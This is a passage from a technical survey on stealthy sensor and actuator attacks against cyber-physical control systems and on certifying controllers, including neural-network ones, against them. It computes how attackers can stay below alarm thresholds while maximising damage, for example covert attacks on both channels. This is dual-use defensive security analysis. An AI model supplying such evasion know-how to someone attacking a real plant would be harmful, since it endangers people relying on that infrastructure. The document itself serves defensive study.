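The worst attack on the tank was easy to find because it pushed steadily in one direction. On a larger plant, the most damaging timing is not obvious, and a search for it can stop at a local maximum. *On the Computation of Worst Attacks* (Hirzallah and Voulgaris, 2017) avoids this problem for linear plants when damage is measured as the largest deviation at any time.

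They fix a time n and maximise the deviation z at that time alone. In a linear plant it is a weighted sum of the attack values d,

z(n) = Φ(n)d(0) + Φ(n−1)d(1) + … + Φ(0)d(n),

where Φ(k) is the deviation that one unit of attack causes k steps later. The limits on the monitored signals, and on the size of the attack, are also limits on weighted sums. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Repeating this for every n and keeping the largest answer gives the true worst case over the period.

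For the tank, the largest deviation after n steps is 0.8 − 0.9ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ, which is 0.45 after 10 steps, 0.68 after 20 and 0.79 after 50. An exact analysis of only the first ten steps would therefore miss nearly half of the eventual damage.

The result also depends on whether the attacker minds being discovered afterwards. If the tank's attacker stopped at the worst point, the next genuine reading would give a residual of 1, five times the threshold. To stay undetected, the attacker has to send false readings for another five steps, until the estimation error falls below 0.2. Hirzallah and Voulgaris solve both versions. An attacker who accepts discovery at the end faces fewer constraints, so can do at least as much damage. If only the damage during the attack matters, a single linear program is enough.

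They also propose improving the controller in rounds. In each round, the designer computes the worst attack on the current controller, then looks for a controller that performs better and does no worse against that attack. They conclude that the bound on the damage never rises, which is true of a crude bound, the controller's worst amplification of any attack (stealthy or not) multiplied by the largest permitted attack. But each new controller is checked against only one attack, so another stealthy attack could do more damage than before, as can also happen when a grid is hardened in rounds.

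### Ellipsoids around the reachable set

Linear programs need a finite time horizon. To cover unlimited time, the defender can look for a region that the plant's state can never leave under a stealthy attack. Such a region contains the whole reachable set.

The usual choice is an ellipsoid, the set of states with eᵀPe ≤ 1 for some matrix P. Write V = eᵀPe. For the tank's estimation error, it is enough to find a P and a number α between 0 and 1 such that

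V⁺ ≤ αV + (1 − α)(r/0.2)²

for all e and r. If V is at most 1 and the alarm is silent, the right-hand side is at most 1, so V stays at most 1 at the next step and at every step after that. With P = 1 and α = 0.9, the condition becomes

(0.9e − 0.5r)² ≤ 0.9e² + 2.5r².

The right-hand side minus the left is (0.3e + 1.5r)², which is never negative, so |e| ≤ 1 at all times. This is the same bound as before, but the method extends to plants with many states. For those plants, P is a matrix, the condition is that a certain quadratic expression is never negative, and a semidefinite program finds the smallest ellipsoid that satisfies it.

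*Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) applies the method in the same two stages as the tank calculation. It encloses the estimation error in an ellipsoid, then encloses the states of the plant and controller, assuming the error can be anywhere in that ellipsoid at any moment. Carlos Murguia, a co-author, helped develop the method.

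The second stage can be very loose because the actual estimation error changes gradually. Suppose the tank's controller used u = −1.4x̂. Then x⁺ = −0.5x + 1.4e, and the two-stage bound is 1.4/0.5 = 2.8. The state could reach 2.8 only if the error jumped between −1 and 1 at every step, and no stealthy attacker can cause that. The true worst case is 0.93, a third of the bound.

The defender also has to decide how to measure the ellipsoid. Volume is a common measure, but a long, thin ellipsoid can have a small volume and still reach a dangerous state. If the defender knows which states are dangerous, the distance from the ellipsoid to the nearest one is more informative. The plant is safe from every attack in the threat model if the ellipsoid contains no dangerous states, but if it contains any, the analysis can't establish whether the plant is safe.

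### The output-to-output gain

A brief spike may matter less than the total disruption over time. The output-to-output gain compares the total damage energy with the total residual energy:

γ\* = largest value of Σp² / Σr² over all attacks,

where p is the deviation that counts as damage. If the alarm keeps the residual energy below τ, the damage energy is at most γ\*τ.

To prove an upper bound on the gain, the defender looks for a storage function, V = zᵀPz, which is never negative and is zero when the plant is at rest (z is the combined state of plant, controller and estimator). Suppose that at every step, whatever the attacker does,

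V⁺ − V ≤ γr² − p².

Summing this inequality over time from a start at rest cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves Σp² ≤ γΣr². This bound therefore holds for any γ for which such a V exists.

If z⁺ = Az + Ba, p = Cz and r = Ez + Fa, the condition concerns a single matrix. The semidefinite program is to minimise γ ≥ 0 over P ⪰ 0 such that

[ AᵀPA − P + CᵀC − γEᵀE,  AᵀPB − γEᵀF ;  BᵀPA − γFᵀE,  BᵀPB − γFᵀF ] ⪯ 0.

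The semicolon starts the second row, and ⪯ 0 means the matrix's quadratic form is never positive. Anand and colleagues report that, by a duality argument, the smallest such γ equals the gain, so using a storage function does not loosen the bound.

The tank's gain is 16. Over 1,000 steps with the residual at 0.2, the residual energy is 40, so the damage energy is at most 640. The root-mean-square deviation is therefore at most 0.8, in line with the earlier bound. On other plants the peak and energy figures can differ, because a fluctuating attack may produce a high peak without much sustained deviation.

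### When the gain is infinite

Suppose the tank's deviations grow by 10% per step when left alone, so the plant is x⁺ = 1.1x + u, and the controller is u = −0.6x̂. In normal running this works well. The deviation halves at every step once the estimate is right. Under a sensor attack, however,

e⁺ = 1.1e − 0.5r.

A single residual of −0.2 creates an error of 0.1. The attacker can then hold the residual at zero while the error grows by 10% per step, reaching about 12 after 50 steps and increasing without limit. The level follows the error. The gain is infinite because the total residual energy is only 0.04 while the error is unbounded. Lowering the threshold only delays the damage.

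The mathematical cause is an unstable zero, as in Gurpegui and colleagues' example. Hirzallah and Voulgaris trace these unlimited stealthy attacks to the plant's own unstable zeros if the attacker controls the actuators, and to its unstable poles if the attacker controls all the sensors. Unstable poles are modes that grow when nobody controls the plant, such as the vertical displacement of a tokamak plasma. Sampling the sensors and updating the commands at different rates can remove the danger from an actuator attack, but not from an attack on every sensor.

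An infinite figure tells the defender that the plant has a serious weakness, but it cannot rank two controllers if both are infinite. One remedy is to limit the attack's energy as well. If the storage function satisfies

V⁺ − V ≤ γr² + κa² − p²,

then the damage energy is at most γτ + κE, where E is the limit on the attack's energy. The program now minimises this sum over γ, κ and P. A finite answer exists whenever the closed loop is stable, since the defender can set γ to zero and use the ordinary bound on how far the loop amplifies a disturbance. For the unstable tank, this gives damage energy of at most 2.25E.

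The figure is finite because of an extra assumption about the attacker, and the defender has to justify the value of E with something such as a physical limit on a sensor's range. Another variant of the gain requires the plant to return to rest after the attack, which removes the problem of growing patterns, but patterns that neither grow nor shrink can still make the gain infinite. For positive systems, a version that adds absolute values instead of squares can be computed with just a linear program, which makes it practical for larger plants.

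### Attacks on both channels

None of these bounds covers a covert attack, in which an attacker with a perfect plant model controls both sensors and actuators. The attacker changes the command, calculates how much the change will move each measurement, and subtracts that amount from the readings. The controller and the alarm then receive the same readings they would have received without the attack.

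In the stable tank, a constant extra command of c eventually raises the level by 10c. The residual doesn't change, so no alarm test would detect the attack at any threshold. Retraining a learned controller would not help either, because it receives the same inputs as in normal operation. The model puts no limit on c, so only the physical limits of the actuators cap the damage.

A small error in the attacker's model may not help the defender much. Suppose the attacker believes that the tank keeps 0.89 of its deviation per step, when the true figure is 0.9. The subtraction is then slightly wrong, and the error shows up in the residual, which settles at about 0.15c. The attacker can therefore raise c to 1.32 before the alarm sounds, which puts the level 12.4 cm too high. That is more than 15 times the worst case for an attacker with the sensor alone.

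The defender can deliberately make the attacker's model less accurate. In multiplicative watermarking, a secret filter alters the measurements before they cross the network, and a matching filter at the controller undoes the change. An attacker who doesn't know the filter subtracts the wrong signal when trying to hide the attack, so part of the attack reaches the alarm. This protection works only while the filter stays secret.

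### Controllers that differ only under attack

The defender can sometimes reduce the damage by changing the controller without changing its normal behaviour. Suppose the stable tank's controller used the reading directly, with u = −0.4(x + a), instead of the estimate. When the estimate is correct and nobody is attacking, the reading and the estimate are equal, so the two controllers issue identical commands. Under attack the new controller gives

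x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.4e − 0.4r,

and the worst undetected deviation rises from 0.8 to 0.96. No amount of noise-free testing in normal service would reveal the difference.

Huisman and colleagues search systematically for the best such controller. They start from an existing controller and add combinations of sensor readings to its internal memory, chosen so that the commands stay the same when there are no disturbances. This requires sensors that measure physically related quantities, such as position and speed, but not duplicate sensors. Huisman and colleagues then minimise the size of the ellipsoid around the states that a stealthy attacker can reach.

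The test case has two pumps feeding four tanks, and the original controller uses only the sensors on the lower two tanks, numbered 1 and 2. The table gives the size of the ellipsoid, measured by the sum of its squared half-widths.

| Sensors attacked | Original controller | Redesigned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,360 | 75,785 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| 2 and 4 | 561,965 | 477,978 |
| All four | 1,326,004 | 1,115,141 |

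Apart from the attack on sensor 4, the reductions are 11 to 16%, but these are for squared half-widths, so the typical width falls by only 6 to 8%. The ellipsoids are also only upper bounds, so a smaller ellipsoid does not prove that the reachable set inside it is smaller. In a simulated attack on sensor 1, the new controller reduced the disturbance in tanks 1 and 4 and slightly increased it in tanks 2 and 3.

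The differences between the rows are far larger. An attack on sensor 4 does almost no damage because the original controller ignores that sensor. A defender who can secure only one or two sensors learns more from comparing the rows than from the redesign.

Two learned controllers with the same reward in training can have different worst cases. Huisman and colleagues' program can't determine which of two neural networks has the less damaging worst case, because it requires a linear controller.

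### Where to put the sensors

On a large network, the operator can't monitor everything. Choosing where to place monitors is another game in which the attacker moves second:

minₘ maxₐ J(a, m),

where m is the set of monitored nodes and a is the node that the attacker picks after seeing them.

Anand and colleagues describe an early version that sets the damage equal to the attacked node's betweenness centrality, which measures how many of the network's shortest routes pass through that node. The damage is zero if the defender has chosen the same node. Centrality is quick to compute but ignores how disturbances spread over time. Later studies use the output-to-output gain as J.

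The two can lead a defender to very different choices. Suppose a network of 50 nodes has five hubs joined in a ring, with nine outer nodes attached to each hub. No shortest route between two other nodes passes through an outer node, so the centrality model assigns zero damage to attacks on outer nodes. Under this model, a defender who secretly places one monitor would choose a hub at random and expect to lose four fifths of a hub's centrality.

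Now suppose the nodes are connected tanks whose levels change continuously, and the attacker disturbs an outer tank to upset its hub. If neither tank has a monitor, the nearest monitor is at least one tank further away than the hub. Each tank smooths out rapid fluctuations, so the faster the attack signal fluctuates, the weaker it is at the monitor relative to the hub. By speeding up the signal, the attacker can make the ratio of damage to residual as large as they like, so the gain is infinite.

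To prevent this when any other node might be the target, every node must have a monitor or be next to one that does. Graph theorists call the monitored nodes a dominating set, and Anand and colleagues cite work that uses this condition to identify placements with infinite impact. In the 50-node network, five monitors meet the condition only if each hub has one. With four monitors, some attack always has infinite gain.

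The condition also makes the game easier to solve. With six monitors there are about 15.9 million possible placements, but only 45 are dominating sets (the five hubs and any one outer node). For each placement, the defender has to solve one semidefinite program for every pairing of the 50 attacked nodes with their 49 possible targets. The condition cuts the total from about 39 billion programs to about 110,000. The saving is large because the network is regular. A plain ring of 50 nodes would need at least 17 monitors to meet the condition.

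The infinite gain also depends on an attacker who can send signals that change arbitrarily fast, but a real valve has a limited speed. The dominating-set condition is therefore a cautious rule for placing monitors, and violating it does not necessarily expose a real plant to unlimited damage.

### Nonlinear plants

Most of the formulas above need a linear plant. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to nonlinear plants subject to random disturbances. The attacker replaces the natural disturbance with one that has an added bias θ, which can vary with time and the plant's state.

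In place of a particular alarm, they measure stealth by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which compares the probabilities of what a detector would see with and without the attack. For this kind of attack it is half the expected energy of the bias:

D = ½ E ∫ θ² dt.

D limits every possible alarm test, including ones that nobody has invented yet, because

P(false alarm) + P(missed attack) ≥ 1 − √(D/2).

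A constant bias of 0.2 for one unit of time gives D = 0.02, so the detector's two error probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Tossing a coin gives a sum of 1, so even the best possible detector is barely better than guessing. After 25 units of time, D is 0.5 and the lower bound on the sum falls to 0.5.

The attacker maximises the expected cost E[C] minus λD, where λ sets the price of being conspicuous. The best achievable value is

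λ log E₀[exp(C/λ)],

where E₀ is the average over runs without an attack. The defender can therefore estimate it by simulating the plant in normal running, with whatever controller is installed. That includes a neural network, since the formula needs only the cost of each run.

The exponential gives rare disasters much more weight than an ordinary average. Suppose 1% of normal runs end in a crash that does damage of 1, the rest do no damage, and λ is 0.2. The average damage is 0.01, but the formula gives 0.18. The corresponding attack raises the probability of a crash from 1% to 60%. Its D is about 2.1, which is not especially stealthy, and a higher λ would restrict the attacker more.

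Patil and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot avoiding an unsafe region and a car staying on a road, and plotted 100 runs for each case. No runs failed without an attack, but some failed under attack, and more did so when λ was lower. When the controller responded by solving the zero-sum game between it and the attacker, a nonlinear form of H-infinity control, the robot and the car again stayed safe. The solution requires the penalty on commands to be low wherever the noise is strong, in an exact proportion. It also assumes that the controller measures the full state and that the detector observes the disturbance directly, which is more than most plants allow.

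The damage figure is an estimate, not a proven bound. Patil and colleagues used 10,000 simulated runs at a time and have not yet worked out how many are enough. If one in 100,000 normal runs has a crash, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 10,000 will contain none, which would make the estimated damage zero. With λ at 0.05, the true value would be 0.42.

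## How can a neural-network controller be certified when the plant model is known?

The calculation for the tank with an alarm first showed that the alarm and the estimator kept the estimation error within 1 cm whatever the controller did. It then used that bound to show that the rule u = −0.4x̂ kept the level within 0.8 cm of its set point. If a neural network replaces that rule, the defender has to redo only the second step. The proof has to cover infinitely many inputs, so running the network on one input at a time is not enough.

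### How large a perturbation to allow

Certifying a network requires choosing a radius that limits how far its input may deviate. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that earlier work on training certifiable networks mostly considered small neighbourhoods around individual examples. In a control loop, the radius should come from the alarm and the estimator, because a small radius picked by convention has no connection with what an attacker can do to the plant. For the tank, this gives |e| ≤ 1.

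Suppose the network's command always stays within 0.05 of −0.4x̂, and write d for the difference. Since x̂ = x − e,

x⁺ = 0.9x − 0.4(x − e) + d = 0.5x + 0.4e + d.

With |e| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.05, the deviation never exceeds (0.4 + 0.05)/0.5 = 0.9 cm. Replacing the linear rule with the network therefore raises the certified worst case from 0.8 cm to 0.9 cm.

The network has to stay close to the linear rule only on inputs that can occur. If the level is within 0.9 and the error within 1, the estimate is within 1.9, and for estimates in that range the network keeps the next level within 0.9. A tank that starts at its set point therefore never leaves the range the proof covers.

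The radius must cover the estimation error that a stealthy attacker can build up over many steps, which can exceed the alarm threshold of 0.2. With 0.2 as the radius, the same formula would give (0.08 + 0.05)/0.5 = 0.26, but that bound holds only for an attacker who can shift the estimate by at most 0.2. A real stealthy attacker could exceed the 0.26 bound threefold.

For a plant with several states, the error bound is usually an ellipsoid eᵀPe ≤ 1. Many verifiers accept only boxes, and the smallest box around the ellipsoid has half-width √(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ along coordinate i. The box includes combinations of errors that no stealthy attacker can produce, so the resulting bound is still valid but looser.

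### When the estimator and the policy separate

The error bound holds for every policy because the command cancels out of the estimation error. This requires the plant's next state to be a linear function of its present state plus a term that depends only on the command. The estimator must also receive the command that the plant actually carries out, after any valve limits, so the bound does not cover actuator attacks.

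The policy must act on the estimate too. If the network reads the raw sensor value instead, the perturbation is the attack a = r − e, which can be as large as 1.2. The same closeness of 0.05 must then hold over a wider range of inputs, and the bound rises from 0.9 to 1.06.

The separation fails on most nonlinear plants. Suppose opening the valve also slows the tank's natural recovery, so that x⁺ = (0.9 + 0.05u)x + u. With a matching estimator, the error follows

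e⁺ = (0.9 + 0.05u)e − 0.5r,

and the command no longer cancels. A policy that holds u near 1 lets the error grow towards 0.1/0.05 = 2. If the valve limits u to between −1 and 1, the defender can use |e| ≤ 2 for every policy and carry on as before. The alternative is to analyse the estimator and the policy together.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, take this second approach. They treat the plant's state and the estimation error as one combined state, and both their estimator and their policy contain neural networks. They note that the optimal controller for a linear plant needs only the state estimate, a result known as the separation principle. For nonlinear plants, they also give the policy the measurement, so it can respond differently to two true states that share the same estimate.

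### Bounding the network's output

A small network shows how a program can prove the closeness of 0.05. Let

π(x̂) = −0.42 max(0, x̂) + 0.38 max(0, −x̂).

Each max(0, ·) is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common nonlinear step in neural networks. This network corrects high levels slightly too strongly and low levels slightly too weakly. Its true difference d from −0.4x̂ lies between −0.038 and 0 over the range from −1.9 to 1.9.

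The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each quantity with its range. Both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1.9, and 0.4x̂ lies between −0.76 and 0.76. Adding the extremes puts d between −1.56 and 1.48, a range 80 times too wide. The method treats the three terms as independent even though they all depend on the same x̂, so it includes impossible cases where one neuron receives a high level while the other receives a low one.

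Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x̂. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a verifier encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z lies between l < 0 and h > 0, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. Here, with α = 0.5, max(0, x̂) lies between 0.5x̂ and 0.5x̂ + 0.95, and max(0, −x̂) lies between −0.5x̂ and −0.5x̂ + 0.95. Substituting these lines into d makes the x̂ terms cancel and leaves

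−0.399 ≤ d ≤ 0.361.

This is much better, but not enough to prove 0.05. In a deeper network, the program starts at the output and works back through the layers, choosing the upper or lower line for each neuron according to the sign of its coefficient. Li and colleagues say this takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient in training.

Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. On each half, one ReLU is zero and the other equals its input, so the lines are exact and the program computes the true range, −0.038 to 0. This improves the certified level.

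| Method | Range proved for d | Certified deviation of the tank, cm |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.56 to 1.48 | no finite bound |
| Linear relaxation | −0.40 to 0.36 | 2.1 |
| Linear relaxation, split at zero | −0.038 to 0 | 0.88 |
| Exact worst case | −0.038 to 0 | 0.81 |

(The ranges for d cover inputs up to 1.9. The figure of 2.1 needs inputs up to 3.1, because a level of 2.1 allows larger estimates.) The gap between 0.88 and 0.81 remains because the network's error reaches 0.038 only at the end of its input range. When the tank is at its worst, the network's input, the estimate, is about 0.19 and its error is 0.004.

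On a real network, nobody knows in advance where to split, so Li and colleagues describe branch and bound. The alpha-beta-CROWN program computes bounds over the whole input box, cuts the box in two if the bounds are inconclusive, and repeats this for every piece whose bounds are still inconclusive. It usually cuts in the direction where the linear bound changes most across the piece. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

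Before these steps, the program searches for a counterexample by following gradients. It reports the property as verified, falsified or unknown, and "unknown" means only that time ran out.

### Following the loop step by step

To find the reachable set over several steps, a program starts from a set of possible states and adds the permitted estimation errors. It bounds the network's commands over all the resulting estimates, applies the plant model to the states and commands, and encloses the resulting states in a simple shape. That shape is the starting set for the next step.

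Enclosures can grow far beyond the exact worst case. Suppose the program uses interval arithmetic on the tank, which starts at its set point, and allows any error up to 1 from the start. After one step the level lies between −0.42 and 0.38. After two, the interval runs from −0.96 to 0.88, already beyond the exact worst case, and after ten it reaches about 17 cm in both directions. This again happens because the program loses the connection between the level and the command. It combines the highest level with the most positive command, although the network outputs that command only when the estimate is low. Keeping the command as −0.4x̂ + d preserves the connection, and the enclosure settles at 0.88.

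The enclosure can also grow because of its shape. If a plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees without enlarging it, the smallest upright box around the result is about 1.4 times as wide. After ten such steps, the box would be 32 times as wide, while the true set would still be its original size. The better tools therefore use shapes that can tilt or bend.

Splitting the ranges helps with both problems. If the program cuts the level (from −0.9 to 0.9) and the estimation error (from −1 to 1) into pieces 0.1 wide, it has 360 combinations to check. Even plain interval arithmetic then shows that the next level stays between −0.9 and 0.9 in every case. Since the level started in that same interval, the bound holds for all time.

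The trouble is the number of pieces. A plant with 12 states and 12 estimation errors, each cut 20 ways, would need about 10³¹.

Splitting is harder with falsified readings than with an uncertain starting state. The starting state is set only once, so a program can split the range of possible starting states and follow each piece to the end. An attacker can make a new choice at every step, and following just two cases per step would create about 10¹⁵ combinations after 50 steps. The program therefore has to merge pieces as it goes, which brings back some of the swelling that splitting removed.

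### What the tools can verify

An annual competition gives the best comparison of tools for this task. In the 2026 round, four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems on the same hardware (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The table shows some results for the three tools that kept the controller's real update interval.

| Plant | Hidden layers × neurons | Uncertainty at the start | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
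|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another (6 states) | 5 × 20 | positions ±10 and ±0.5, speeds ±0.1 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor (12 states) | 3 × 64 | position and velocity ±0.4 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Robot, standard training (4 states) | 2 × 64 | position ±0.1 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Robot, robust training (4 states) | 2 × 64 | position ±0.1 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
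| Spacecraft docking (4 states) | 2 × 256 | position ±18, velocity ±0.28 | undecided | no result | undecided |

Existing tools can verify a neural-network controller for a twelve-state quadrotor, but the computation needed depends heavily on the tool. CROWN-Reach, which extends alpha-beta-CROWN, proved the required property by splitting the starting states into 1,024 subsets. CORA proved the same property about a hundred times faster with polynomial zonotopes, a family of curved shapes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting region a hundredth as wide in each direction.

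The number of states does not reliably predict how hard a controller is to verify. The docking problem has only four states, linear dynamics and simulations that look stable, yet CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. Balancing a pole on a cart also involves four states, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds must enclose the reachable states through 500 control steps. CORA verified that controller only after shrinking the starting region to 40% of its width in each direction, leaving less than 3% of its volume.

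The networks in the competition are all small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The verdicts hardly changed from 2025 to 2026, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several problems. The DIII-D plasma controller has only three layers, but it commands 18 coils, whereas no controller in the competition sends more than six commands.

These benchmarks mostly test uncertainty in the starting state rather than attacks. One, a simple car model, includes a disturbance of up to 0.0001 in acceleration. JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant, so its proof wouldn't cover an attacker who varies the disturbance over time.

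An aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark comes closer to modelling an opponent. The network advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how sharply to comply. For one initial descent rate, CORA proved that the aircraft avoid each other if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. CORA found a near-collision when the pilot always picked the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

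The verdict also depends on how often the controller updates its command. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, and it found that a pendulum controller violates its specification. The other three tools updated the command every 0.05 seconds and proved that the same network satisfies the specification.

### Certificates for all time

Most reachability calculations stop at a chosen time. To cover an attack of unlimited length, the defender can look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the set point, positive everywhere else, and shrinks at every step:

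V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with κ between 0 and 1.

If the inequality holds throughout a region that the plant cannot leave, every run that starts there returns to the set point. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the plant returns to the set point.

Under a continuing attack, V need not shrink to zero. The defender can allow for this by adding a term:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν,

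where ν is the most that any permitted perturbation can add in one step. Once V is at or below ν/κ, it stays there. Li and colleagues give a version of this result for bounded disturbances. For the tank, V = |x|, κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, so the bound is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, as before.

The Lyapunov form has an advantage on larger plants because its condition is a single inequality. A verifier can check this inequality over all states and estimation errors at once, even if the plant is nonlinear and V is a neural network. The verifier treats the estimation error as an extra input with its own limits.

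A barrier function addresses only whether the plant can ever leave a given safe region. The function, h, is positive inside the region and zero on its edge. In continuous time, the usual condition is that h falls no faster than in proportion to its own value, so it cannot cross zero. If the tank overflows at 1.5 cm, the defender can take h = 1.5 − |x|. From any level within 1.5, the next level is at most 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.45 = 1.2, so a stealthy attacker can't make the tank overflow. This proof requires the network to stay within 0.05 of the linear rule for estimates up to 2.5, and the two-neuron network barely meets this requirement.

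One practical obstacle is that verifiers work on box-shaped sets of states, while the region V < ρ usually has a curved edge. Earlier studies required V to decrease throughout the box, including at states from which the plant might never recover. Yang and colleagues require only that, at each point in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V decreases and the next state stays in the box. On a six-state quadrotor, the older condition failed because the search for counterexamples always found one.

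They trained controllers against counterexamples from a gradient search that takes little compute, then ran alpha-beta-CROWN. Shi and colleagues put the verifier's calculation into the training. Their method penalises the proved upper bound on the violation over whole regions, rather than violations at sampled points as in ordinary training. This works because the bound changes smoothly enough with the coefficients for gradient training. The program splits regions that remain hard to verify and passes the final list to the verifier.

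| Plant | Dimensions of V | Verification time, Yang and colleagues | Verification time, Shi and colleagues | Growth of certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state measured | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2× |
| Pendulum, angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 2× |
| Planar quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16× |
| Planar quadrotor, distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164× |

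The gain is large and consistent with the competition's robot example, where a controller trained on sets of inputs was up to 180 times faster to verify than one trained on single points. A defender should therefore decide before training a controller whether it will need to be certified.

Verification is still difficult in eight dimensions. The last proof in the table used about 2.7 billion pieces, and without the regions from training, the verifier timed out after 12 hours. The certified region fills only about a thousandth of the box under study. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a region two fifths as wide as the box in all eight directions would have roughly that volume. However, the guarantee no longer holds if an attacker pushes the plant outside the certified region.

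The proofs also assume that no one has tampered with the sensor readings. In Yang and colleagues' setting, only the starting conditions are uncertain, and the certificate shows that the estimation error eventually disappears. A stealthy attacker keeps the error from disappearing. To cover the attack, the defender would have to add the alarm-limited residual as an input and accept a bound of the form ν/κ instead. The quadrotor's distance sensor takes six readings, so the verifier would have to search 14 dimensions instead of eight.

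### Quadratic constraints

Another family of methods describes the network with quadratic inequalities and solves a single semidefinite program, without splitting anything. For a ReLU with input z and output v = max(0, z), three facts hold:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and v(v − z) = 0.

The program looks for a weighted sum of such facts, one set per neuron, that implies the desired bound. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, sets out the framework, which Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas developed. The condition is

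M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0.

The matrix P describes the permitted inputs, Q the neurons and S the output limit. Each matrix defines a quadratic expression in the values of all the neurons. For permitted inputs, the expressions for P and Q are never negative. The sum of all three is never positive, so the expression for S cannot be positive. S is chosen so that the output is within its limit whenever its expression is not positive.

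The two-neuron network satisfies one simple constraint of this kind. Its command always lies between −0.38x̂ and −0.42x̂, so

(u + 0.38x̂)(u + 0.42x̂) ≤ 0.

This describes the network better than "within 0.05 of −0.4x̂" does, because the permitted difference shrinks as the estimate approaches zero. With V = x², the constraint implies

(x⁺)² ≤ 0.48x² + 0.52 × 0.81² × e²

for every level and error. If |x| ≤ 0.81 and |e| ≤ 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.81², so the level never passes 0.81 cm. To two decimal places this is the exact worst case, which the split linear bounds missed.

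Quadratic methods can also use the ellipsoid around the estimation error directly, instead of enclosing it in a box, but they handle large networks poorly. For a network like the competition's quadrotor controller, with 12 inputs and 192 hidden neurons, the matrices would have 205 rows, and comparing every pair of neurons within each layer would add about 6,000 unknowns. Li and colleagues say that such methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of the parallel hardware that speeds up branch and bound. Kishida's control example has two states and three hidden neurons, and covers one time step.

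### Perturbations known only by their averages

Sometimes the defender has no hard limit on a perturbation, only its mean and covariance from past data. Kishida adapts the quadratic method to this case with a risk measure from finance, worst-case conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). CVaR at level ε is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. Worst-case CVaR is the highest such average over all probability distributions with the given mean and covariance, so the defender doesn't have to assume the perturbation is normally distributed.

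For a perturbation with mean zero, covariance Σ and n components, the method replaces the hard limit with the ellipsoid

xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ n/ε.

Suppose a sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.05. At ε = 0.1 the radius is 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16, roughly twice the radius that would contain 90% of normally distributed errors. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.5. A smaller ε gives a safer but looser bound, and the radius grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

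In this case the ellipsoid matches the one from an earlier method based on confidence levels. The CVaR version can also handle other input shapes, such as polytopes, which have flat sides.

Distributions with the same mean and covariance can still give very different results. In Kishida's control example, samples from a heavy-tailed distribution fell outside the computed safe sets. In a separate test on images of handwritten digits, random inputs with the same mean and covariance produced no errors when they were normally distributed, but an error rate of nearly 6% when they were heavy-tailed.

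This makes the method better suited to noise or weather than to sabotage. Even if an alarm could force the attacker to preserve the mean and covariance of the sensor's error, the attacker could leave 90% of readings alone and shift the rest by 0.16 in either direction. CVaR limits the average damage in that tail for one step, but the attacker can still save the large errors for when the plant is closest to its limit, or make several in a row in the same direction.

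## What can be established with only a simulator?

The verifiers described so far need the plant's equations, because they apply those equations to whole sets of states at once. A defender may have only a simulator, a program that takes one state and one command and returns the next state. Its code may be secret or too complicated to analyse, but the defender can run it as often as the computing budget allows.

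The defender can use those runs to calculate a statistical guarantee on the policy's reward. The defender can also train an attacker inside the simulator to obtain a lower bound on the worst damage. Both results carry over to the real plant only as far as the simulator matches it.

### When the policy sees a false state

The usual model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. The plant is in a state s, the policy π chooses a command u and earns a reward r(s, u), and the next state depends only on s, u and chance. In 2020 Huan Zhang and co-authors added an attacker to form the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The attacker shows the policy a false state s̃ while the plant remains in s. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses the standard limit, under which every component of s̃ must lie within ε of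 its true value. The model has no alarm, so ε must limit how far the attacker can falsify the state, as the alarm threshold did earlier.

Let V(s) be the lowest expected reward to which an attacker can reduce a fixed policy, starting from s. It satisfies

V(s) = min over s̃ of Σᵤ π(u|s̃) [r(s, u) + γ E V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. At each step the attacker picks the false state that minimises the present reward plus the worst that can follow.

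On a small grid of states, a program can solve this by applying the formula repeatedly until V stops changing. That is impractical with dozens of continuous sensor readings, so the defender must either prove that V cannot fall below some number or approximate the minimum by training an attacker. If the reward is the negative of the damage, a guaranteed minimum reward is an upper bound on the damage.

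### Adding noise on purpose

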